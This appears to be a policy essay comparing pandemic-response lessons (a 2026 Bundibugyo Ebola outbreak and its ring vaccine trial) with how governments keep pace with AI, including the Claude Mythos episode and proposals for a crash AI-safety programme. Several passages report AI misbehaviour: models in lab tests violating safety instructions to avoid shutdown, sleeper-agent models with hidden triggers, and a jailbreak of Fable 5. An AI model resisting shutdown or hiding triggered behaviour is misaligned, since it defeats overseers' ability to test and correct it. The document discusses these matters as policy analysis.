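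Most clinics and field laboratories in the response used GeneXpert, a machine whose Ebola test detects the Zaire species but not Bundibugyo. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) attributes substantial delays in confirming and isolating cases to this limitation. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Nuzzo, 2026) points out that scientists had known about Bundibugyo for nearly two decades and could already test for it. But there was no way to get those tests approved, made and delivered to places like Mongbwalu.

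Uganda's early response helped it end its outbreak without a vaccine. The virus arrived from the Congo in May. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, found no new cases after 21 June and declared the outbreak over on 28 July. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* credits health authorities with moving fast once laboratories had confirmed the first cases. Uganda's task was easier than the Congo's, because its cases came from travellers and it did not have to find hundreds of patients at once in a conflict zone. Its experience mostly supports catching outbreaks while they are small.

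### Finding the contacts

Health workers can stop Ebola without a vaccine by finding everyone who has been near a patient, watching them for symptoms and isolating those who fall ill. If this works, nearly every new patient is already on a list. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease*, compared the Congo's performance with the levels needed to end the outbreak. Their figures are for the three weeks to 21 August unless the table gives another date:

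| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts identified for each case | At least 20 | 10.6 |
| New cases already known as contacts | Over 90% | 15–20% (mid-July) |
| Suspected cases tested, among validated alerts | Over 90% | 72% |
| Deaths outside Ebola treatment units | 0% | 59% |
| Affected health zones with a safe burial team | 100% | 49% |

These measures barely improved over the autumn, and one got worse. By early December, only about 11% of new cases were on a contact list and around 60% of deaths still happened outside treatment centres, according to *Weaknesses In Ebola Response ‘Unacceptable’ After 200+ Days* (Cullinan, 2026). The Congo had confirmed 12,840 cases and 6,384 deaths by 6 December.

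The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which has 1,400 people working on the outbreak, thinks the money is not reaching the response. It found ambulances without fuel, unpaid staff on strike and surveillance teams that existed only on paper. In a statement that allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026) published in November, MSF called the epidemic out of control. MSF takes part in the response and helps to run the vaccine trial, so it is not disinterested either, but its complaints fit the figures that Kabasele and colleagues took from the government's daily reports.

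Fighting and displacement make all of this harder. Teams cannot trace contacts in villages that are unsafe to enter, and miners and refugees move on before anyone can follow up with them. It is uncertain how much of the failure this explains. Kapila cites research on the Congo's 2018 to 2019 Ebola epidemic that found violence caused serious disruption, and other research that found only a modest link between violence and how fast the virus spread. He concludes that conflict and weak, underfunded health services cannot together explain the whole failure.

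Cuts to American aid are another plausible cause. *The cost of blind spots* argues that closing USAID, the US foreign aid agency, in 2025 weakened the detection of outbreaks. The timing fits, but it is hard to show that a team with American funding would have recognised the April deaths. The cuts also do not explain the fall in Ebola research funding, which came a year earlier. The United States has still helped with this outbreak. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated an emergency centre on 17 May, and the State Department is among the backers of the vaccine trial.

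Trust also matters. Kabasele and colleagues list fear of treatment units as one possible reason so many people die outside them. Olayinka Stephen Ilesanmi, an epidemiologist who worked in Sierra Leone in 2015, recalls in allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (2026) that some families there buried relatives in secret despite warnings. The West African epidemic caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths.

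### How the vaccine trial works

Ebola cases come in clusters, so most people vaccinated in a province-wide trial would never be exposed to the virus. In a ring trial, when a laboratory confirms a case, a team lists the patient's contacts, offers them the vaccine and tracks who falls ill. Researchers turned to this design in West Africa after the clustering of cases had made conventional trials difficult, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

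The team also needs a comparison group for the vaccinated contacts. In West Africa, researchers randomly assigned some rings to immediate vaccination and others to vaccination three weeks later. Suppose 2,000 people get the vaccine at once and 2,000 wait, and 18 people in the first group fall ill and 60 in the second. The vaccine has then prevented 42 of the 60 cases expected without it, so its efficacy is 70%. Researchers leave out people who fall ill in the first ten days or so, because they probably caught the virus before the vaccine could act.

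The Congo's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp lead the country's trial, called Tumaini. It can test several vaccines at once, so a new candidate can join without a separate trial, although the regulator still has to approve each one. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* reports that the trial will measure protection against severe disease and death. Ervebo might provide that protection even if it does little to stop transmission.

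CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the trial gave its first injections of Oxford's vaccine in Bunia on 30 November. By then, CEPI had counted over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 confirmed deaths in the country, slightly fewer than the government had. Doses of Moderna's vaccine had arrived and were due to be given later. The trial has not yet produced efficacy results for any of the vaccines.

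Tumaini should have enough cases, since the Congo confirmed about 630 a week in mid-August and still about 470 a week at the start of December. But its volunteers come from contact lists, so poor contact tracing slows recruitment.

Poor tracing would also limit how much a successful vaccine could help. If only 11 of every 100 new patients were on a contact list beforehand, a perfect vaccine that reached every listed contact in time would directly protect only those 11. It would also prevent the infections they would have passed on, and health workers could get it without being listed, but most chains of infection would continue.

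The Congo had confirmed 2,606 deaths by 21 August, four days before the 100-day deadline, and about 3,800 more by 6 December. Even a perfect vaccine on day 100 could not have prevented more than those later deaths, and given the actual state of contact tracing, it would probably have prevented far fewer.

Supply is unlikely to be the next bottleneck. If each case has 20 contacts and each contact needs two doses, the 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine would cover the contacts of 15,500 cases, which is more than the Congo has had so far. The agencies have also begun to plan for delivery before the results are in, as Gilead and its partners did with lenacapavir. On 19 November they released a plan, which CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) summarises in ten recommendations. These include settling who pays if a vaccine injures someone, agreeing how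 to share doses if the virus spreads to other countries, and getting clinics ready to receive them. Hardly any of the ten depend on which virus is spreading, so the agencies could have written most of the plan before May.

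## How does the pace of AI compare with the pace of governments?

In October 2025 the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Thirteen months later the figure was 41.3%. The European Union took 39 months to bring its AI Act from proposal into force, and many of the Act's duties were due to apply only two years later.

### Two measures of AI progress

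The freelance figures come from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI can do whole paid jobs. It covers 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals had already completed each project, in a median of 11.5 hours and for a median price of $200. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

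| Date | Model | Projects completed to standard | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the two before it are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models account for only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 results, the Center also gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its work. The combined effect of better models and better setups still matters to governments, because anyone who uses these models can set them up in a similar way.

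The index leaves out projects that need physical work or conversations with people, so 41.3% is not the share of all freelance work that AI could take over.

The second measure covers a wider range of abilities. Most AI tests stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 41 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is by comparing models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher for doing well on harder tests. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to a version of GPT-5, from August 2025.

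Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter that month. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this was ahead of the trend. But small differences mean little, since the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has 166 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 in the newsletter.

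The index also has no fixed unit like kilometres per hour. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of extra ability as the step from 85 to 100. The index is good evidence that models keep getting better across many tests, but a minister can't use it to work out how much more harm or good a model could do than the one before it.

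### How long governments took

| Government action | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord on AI | Signing, September 2026 | Deadline for hiring outside auditors, 31 December 2026 | 3 months |
| British AI testing institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | Institute launched, November 2023 | 6 months |
| US AI testing institute | Institute announced, November 2023 | First testing agreements with companies, August 2024 | 10 months |
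| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | Original start date, August 2026 | 63 months |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Agreement to hold talks, November 2013 | Decision to start drafting, November 2026 | 13 years |

The AI Act ran into trouble because the technology changed while legislators were negotiating. The European Commission's draft sorted AI systems by use and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the draft was proposed, and the final law added a chapter on general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out.

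The high-risk duties have taken even longer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Companies given until August 2028 would have to comply more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the duties.

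AI can change a great deal in that time. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over 39 months, the tasks would become about 50 times longer at the slower rate and about 860 times longer at the faster one. Few trends continue that steadily, but even at the slower rate, a description of AI in a bill's first draft would be badly out of date by the time the bill became law.

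Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes much faster, mainly because they did not need new legislation to do it. But without that legislation, neither institute can order a company to hand over a model, so both depend on voluntary agreements.

The work of human evaluators is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to grade projects in the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. Much of the job is opening files in professional software and inspecting them as a client would, which current agents do poorly. A government that wants to test more models this way therefore needs more skilled people, who take time to hire.

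The White House also avoided legislation. AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, under what the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that missed a deadline would probably not be breaking any law.

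The slowest of these efforts concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human orders. In 2013, members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

Governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and countries have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. By comparison, Ukraine's drone programme took about two years to reach more than a million drones a year, though most of them still had human pilots.

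The rollout of rural broadband in the United States was slow because it needed many approvals in sequence, and AI rules seem to follow the same pattern. Governments acted within months when officials could decide alone or companies volunteered, but took years when a parliament or many countries had to agree. Unfortunately, the slower methods are also the ones that can bind unwilling companies.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

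The claim that technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it, known as the pacing problem, is older than modern AI. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), the business writer Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. But speed alone does not explain why governments struggle to time their rules, since they could in principle legislate before a technology spreads.

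David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can change the course of a new technology cheaply but does not yet know which harms will matter. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. When air pollution and congestion later became obvious problems, cities already depended on cars.

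Acting early isn't always right. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of causing a serious harm, early rules cost $1 billion, and changing an established industry later costs $10 billion. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 billion, so early rules look better. If the chance of harm were 5%, the expected cost of waiting would fall to $500 million, and waiting would look better.

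But the early rules may deal with the wrong problem, as rules about dust would have done. If they have only a 50% chance of dealing with the right one, their expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10, which is also $2 billion, so they no longer have an advantage over waiting. This calculation leaves out the damage people suffer while the government waits, which would favour early rules, and the useful products that the rules prevent, which would favour waiting.

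The UN panel calls a related problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but they may get it too late to act. UN News (2026) adds that the technology may have advanced by then.

That last point makes AI harder to regulate than Collingridge's cars. A government that waited to regulate cars ended up with good evidence about them, but one that waits for good evidence about an AI model may get it only after people have stopped using the model. In October 2025 a labour minister could have read, correctly, that agents failed at more than 97% of the freelance projects. A two-year study of those agents, started that month, would not finish until October 2027, long after the results had changed.

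The panel's own work has the same difficulty. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and its preliminary findings, published on 1 July 2026, listed complex or multi-step projects among the things AI still did unreliably. Four months later, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was more than twice the mid-2026 figure. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). It has tried to allow for this by planning shorter briefs in between.

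More rules would not necessarily solve the problem. UN News reports that more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines already exist, but that people rarely test whether they work. Companies do many of the safety assessments of their own models, and most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

### How governments responded to Claude Mythos

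Governments faced a practical test on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company decided not to release it to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed officials in the United States and Britain around the time of the announcement. About a week later, co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

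| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Announces Mythos Preview, limits access and briefs officials |
| April onwards | Anthropic and selected companies | Look for flaws in important software and fix them |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards, to the public |
| About 12 June | US government | Forces Fable 5 offline |
| 29 September | US government and AI companies | Sign the White House accord |
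| November | Banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Tell Congress that hurried fixes have caused outages |

Anthropic made the first decisions about Claude Mythos Preview by itself. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), an editorial from 24 April, praises the company for withholding the model, publishing a detailed account of its abilities, briefing the government and working with important companies on fixes. Amazon's cloud customers could also get access, but only by invitation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that priority goes to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software.

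The company that developed Mythos decided who would get the model and when. It chose cautiously, but a competitor with the same model might have chosen differently. By contrast, a vaccine company can choose when to apply for approval, but it cannot sell a dose until a regulator agrees.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. A government that had planned by the trend would have expected AI to reach this level around November 2026 and been unprepared in April. Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier tools at finding flaws in practice.

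The restriction gave defenders a nine-week head start. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 after only three days, when officials learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Mowshowitz found this reason odd because, he says, everyone already knew that determined experts could jailbreak any model. Anthropic later restored access.

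Three days is far less than any time in the table of laws and agreements above. The government was dealing with one American company that ran the model as an online service and could switch it off for everyone. A government can't have a model switched off this way if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work, because users can keep their own copies. Collingridge's point about control becoming harder over time therefore depends partly on how a company releases its model, because control can already be hard on the first day if the weights are published.

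Stopping access was also much easier than repairing the software. In April, Cyber Daily reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws and that 99% of its discoveries had no fix yet. Before releasing a fix, a software company has to check that it does not break something else, and every customer then has to install it. Linford (2026) reports in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that by November, bank executives and the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, had privately told Congress that rushed fixes had caused recent outages. Linford also reports that an AI system from the security firm Calif had found a critical twelve-year-old flaw in Java, a common programming language.

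Meanwhile, the models kept improving. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, and that Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 89.6%. Each new model can find more flaws before engineers have fixed the ones already found.

### Does society change more slowly than AI?

Some researchers think comparisons like these exaggerate the danger, because a new capability has little effect until people and organisations use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will keep improving quickly and could transform society, but they expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. If they are right, governments should compare their own speed with the speed at which hospitals, employers and courts adopt AI, which is much slower than the rise in AI test scores.

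In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but every drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. An AI system that designed a vaccine in an afternoon would barely shorten its efficacy trial.

History also gives them some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. The essay also argues that the use of AI lags far behind its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

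Some recent evidence supports their side too. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though the first two top its index. Kapoor and colleagues asked agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor's team thinks AI is improving much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at long, untidy ones.

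The UN panel stresses how fast AI has spread instead. The web needed about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Both accounts can be true, because opening a chatbot takes a minute and reorganising a hospital takes years. Which one matters more depends on whether a particular harm needs an organisation to change first:

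| Harm | What has to happen first | Time for governments to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job losses | Employers reorganise their work | Probably years, but less for freelance work |
| Mistakes in hospital care | Hospitals buy and install AI | Usually years |
| Bad medical advice from chatbots | A person asks a question | Very little |
| Fraud and fake sexual images | One person uses an AI tool | Very little |
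| Cyberattacks | An attacker gets a capable model and finds an unfixed flaw | Days to months |
| A biological attack | Someone obtains materials and makes the weapon | Possibly months beforehand, very little afterwards |

The times are rough judgements. Job losses best support the argument of Kapoor and colleagues. A large company that wants to replace a department with AI has to change its software, contracts and management, and officials can watch unemployment figures during those changes. Freelance work is more exposed, because a client can give the next project to an AI agent. The jump on the Remote Labor Index therefore matters sooner for freelance designers than for most salaried staff.

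In medicine, purchasing rules and regulators delay hospitals' use of AI in treatment, but patients can use general-purpose chatbots without waiting for either. They can therefore get a bad diagnosis from a chatbot years before their doctor is allowed to use a specialised model. The UN panel cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness.

The argument fits cyberattacks least well. Criminals don't have to go through a purchasing department, and they can easily retry an attack that fails. It is also easy to check whether an attack has worked, and Kapoor and colleagues think AI improves fastest at tasks of this kind. The slow organisations are mostly the defenders, such as banks, hospitals and government offices. They have to test and install fixes, and their delays give attackers more time to find one that hasn't yet done so.

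It is harder to say whether governments could keep up with AI-assisted biological weapons. AI can supply knowledge, but somebody still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and the police may notice. Once a pathogen is spreading, however, the government's response depends on how quickly a vaccine can be developed. Even in 2020, that took eleven months from genetic sequence to first doses. A few months' warning before an outbreak could matter more than anything officials did after it began.

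It is also unclear how much time governments would have to respond if AI agents acted against their instructions. The panel reports that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The time available would depend on how much access organisations had given their agents by then. An agent that runs part of a bank's systems could do a lot of damage before a person noticed, while one with access only to a test computer could do little.

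Kapoor and colleagues still want serious reform of institutions, and they call society's resilience to harm the most neglected defence. They also want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI down, for instance by speeding up drug testing. Faster testing could bring patients useful treatments years earlier, but removing each obstacle also gives officials less time to notice problems.

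## Would a programme like Operation Warp Speed work for AI?

Whether a programme like Operation Warp Speed would work for AI depends on what it has to deliver. A contract could specify some AI security goals almost as exactly as doses of vaccine, but nobody yet knows how to do that for the larger goal of making advanced AI reliably safe.

### Four proposals

People who call for a crash programme in AI often want different things. The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye wants the United States to reach more powerful AI sooner. In his Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), he proposes aiming for an automated AI researcher that would make ten years of progress in one. The government would define the goal and the tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power, and protect the work from foreign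 spies. He is certain that this would take only a year.

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond proposes a programme that emphasises control. It would make the leading AI companies disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety and alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. Companies could do low-risk work freely, but would have to accept safety tests and outside audits for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. They could do the riskiest training only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. Hammond also wants the government to build models far more powerful than companies can afford, including dangerous ones, so that it learns what is coming years in advance.

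*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, sets out a plan to stop foreign states from stealing, altering or sabotaging American AI. Level 5 is the highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and a system at that level should withstand attacks by the most capable states. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of the best AI and defend it against such an attack. The plan begins with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. Full-scale secure data centres would follow.

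The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the government's testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The larger centre would test models for dangerous abilities, fund safety research and warn the president directly of severe threats. In mid-2025 the institute had a budget of $10 million a year, about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

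| Proposal | Purpose | Budget | Who would lead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed for AI | Automate AI research within a year | Not given | A public-private partnership, with no lead agency named |
| Manhattan Project for AI safety | Study and contain the most powerful models | Several billion dollars | The Energy Department or another civilian agency |
| Security sprint | Protect AI from hostile states, within two to three years | Tens of billions of dollars for the data centres | The National Security Council and the White House science office |
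| National centre | Test models and warn of threats | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | The Commerce Department |

The national centre would cost at most an estimated $430 million to set up and run for a year, less than 3% of the $18 billion usually cited for Operation Warp Speed. That makes it an ordinary agency with a larger budget, which Congress could fund without a crash programme.

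The United States already has a large AI mission, but its main purpose is to use AI to speed up science. In *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, Smith (2026) reports that more than 15 agencies are contributing to its work on health care, energy, infrastructure and national security.

### When does a mission make sense?

D'Souza and colleagues propose a five-part test: national importance, urgency, the need for unusual coordination, a well-defined technological goal and too little private investment. An earlier draft listed only scale, speed and spillovers (effects on people other than the buyer and seller). AI safety would easily pass that shorter test, but the published version is harder to pass because it requires a well-defined goal.

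For a vaccine, officials can write a target product profile that specifies the dose, the required efficacy and the acceptable side effects. Companies then know what to build, and the government knows when to pay. D'Souza and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a profile while much of the basic science is still unsettled. They estimate that, just before the pandemic, mRNA vaccines were at about 6 or 7 on the nine-point readiness scale that engineers use for weapons, and so were mature enough for a crash programme to build on.

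Here is how four possible AI missions do on the five-part test. The ratings are rough judgements.

| | Proving software free of certain flaws | Securing AI against hostile states | Making advanced AI reliably safe | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National importance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Urgency | Yes | Probably | Probably, but nobody knows the deadline | Only if coming second would be costly |
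| Unusual coordination | Yes, to get fixes installed | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Well-defined goal | Yes, for each type of flaw | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Too little private investment | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

Laye's goal, an automated AI researcher, fails on the last row of the table. It would be very valuable to the company that built it, so AI companies don't need a government programme to make them try to build one. Laye also worries that Silicon Valley has little experience of stopping foreign spies. That is a good reason to support a security sprint like Nevo's, but not to pay companies to develop AI faster.

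Nevo's sprint does better because a secure data centre is a definite thing to build. Nevo would have US intelligence agencies and military hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen staff credentials. A contract could require a site to withstand a set number of these attacks. That requirement would be a much clearer standard than "safe AI", although a site that met it could still fail against a later attack.

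### How AI differs from a vaccine

| Question | Covid vaccines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure success? | Yes, by counting cases in a trial | Yes for ability, only partly for safety |
| Is the science mature? | Mostly | Not for safety |
| Who has the know-how? | Companies, universities and public laboratories | Mostly a few companies |
| Is the government the main buyer? | Yes | No |
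| Does the threat adapt? | The virus mutates | Attackers change tactics and models keep improving |
| Can the product do harm? | Rare side effects | Yes, including through deliberate misuse |

Measuring safety is difficult because the worst failures may be rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million tasks. Testers who run 100,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the public then gives the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about ten times a day.

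Testers could catch that fault by running more tasks, but running more tasks won't reveal every fault. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes models that could suddenly refuse requests, target allies or manipulate stock prices. If a model does this only when its input contains a particular phrase or date, no number of tests without that trigger will reveal the behaviour. Vaccine trials rarely have this problem, because the virus infects volunteers in the same way as everyone else.

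The science of AI safety is also less mature than the science behind Covid vaccines, whose makers could build on decades of earlier research. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) says that researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear as models grow, and calls for basic research on how AI systems learn and reason.

Operation Warp Speed relied on private know-how too, but the government had more power over the companies because it was buying the doses and nobody could sell a vaccine without the FDA's permission. It has neither advantage in AI. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, see no prospect of public institutions matching the money, staff and knowledge of private AI companies. This is a problem for Hammond's plan to build models ahead of the industry. When he wrote it in 2023, training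 GPT-4 had cost at most an estimated $200 million, so a few billion dollars would have put the government well ahead.

Checking models takes far less computing power than building them. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a government testing cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train one version of its Llama model. A government that cannot afford to build the best AI may still be able to examine it, if its developer hands it over.

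The government is also a less important customer for AI than it was for vaccines. AI companies sell to businesses and the public worldwide, so a government promise to buy their products would change their plans very little. Companies contribute to the Genesis Mission in the hope of earning revenue later, according to *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), whereas in an advance purchase agreement the government commits its money first. Companies may be willing to contribute to products that they can also sell elsewhere, but they have less reason to contribute to defences that only a government would buy, such as Nevo's data centres, which the government would own.

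Both viruses and attackers adapt. Operation Warp Speed aimed its vaccines at the original virus, and D'Souza and colleagues think that trying to cover future variants as well might have delayed the first doses. But the virus mutated by chance, while hackers deliberately look for whatever a defence has missed. Nevo also expects attackers to adopt new AI tools sooner than defenders. AI security therefore needs people working on it permanently. Missions tend not to last, so a mission could build the first secure data centres, but an ordinary agency would have to keep them secure.

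The last difference is that research on AI safety can itself create something dangerous. Zelikow and colleagues think governments will need models trained specifically to be capable of harm, so that experts can work out how to counter them. They compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists handle deadly pathogens in secure laboratories. But a thief can copy a model's weights and run them anywhere with enough chips.

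Security therefore has to come first. The Federation of American Scientists warns that unless its proposed centre has a sufficiently secure cluster, holding companies' models there would carry an unacceptable risk of theft. Under its plan, construction of the cluster would start only after a year. The most sensitive tests cannot begin until the cluster is built, and hiring more researchers would not bring them forward.

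### Buying software that cannot crash

Some of the most useful work on AI security has an unusually clear goal. A formal proof can establish that a program has a certain property for every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. A computer testing a million inputs a second would need more than twice the age of the universe to try every ten-byte input.

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs use. They took the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs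 to see what makes it crash. Claude turned those tests into proofs, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

Nobody has to read the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), because a separate program checks every step. A buyer therefore doesn't have to trust Claude or Anthropic, or rely on its own ability to judge the work.

This makes pull funding easy to design. Suppose the government offers $500,000 for each of 1,000 important libraries and pays when the checker accepts a proof. It would spend at most $500 million, and nothing on failed attempts. Contractors can run the same checker before they submit a proof, which leaves little to dispute afterwards, whereas vaccine makers had to wait for a trial and then for a regulator's judgement.

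The difficult part is deciding what to prove. If officials paid for proofs of the wrong property, contractors would deliver correct proofs of little value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for inputs under 64 megabytes. They cover 239 test programs, about two per library, so attackers may find other ways into the code. They also assume a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux. Software can also be dangerous without crashing. For example, a password checker that accepted every password could pass a no-crash proof.

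Anthropic and Theorem did all this without a government mission. The remaining work is mostly to cover more software, prove more useful properties and get the corrected versions installed. This is closer to what D'Souza and colleagues call an infrastructure mission, which spreads an existing technology. Nevo asked the Pentagon's DARPA for a programme to make formal proofs practical for organisations without their own experts, and such a programme would still be useful.

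The US government's programme for fixing software flaws is much weaker than Operation Warp Speed. Gold Eagle, launched in July 2026, collects reports of flaws, decides which matter most and coordinates the fixes. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that it mainly coordinates companies and does not order them to fix anything. At the launch, the White House had not said which agency would run it day to day. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts were already asking whether it could get flaws fixed, which matters more than finding more of them. Somebody also needs to pay for testing the fixes, to avoid more outages.

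### Buying safe AI

A contract for a reliably safe AI system is much harder to write. The government could pay for a model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests in a test. But the company could train the model on similar requests, and users might soon find ways round its refusals that the test had not included. Even if the model refused 99.9% of dangerous requests in actual use, it would answer 1,000 out of every million.

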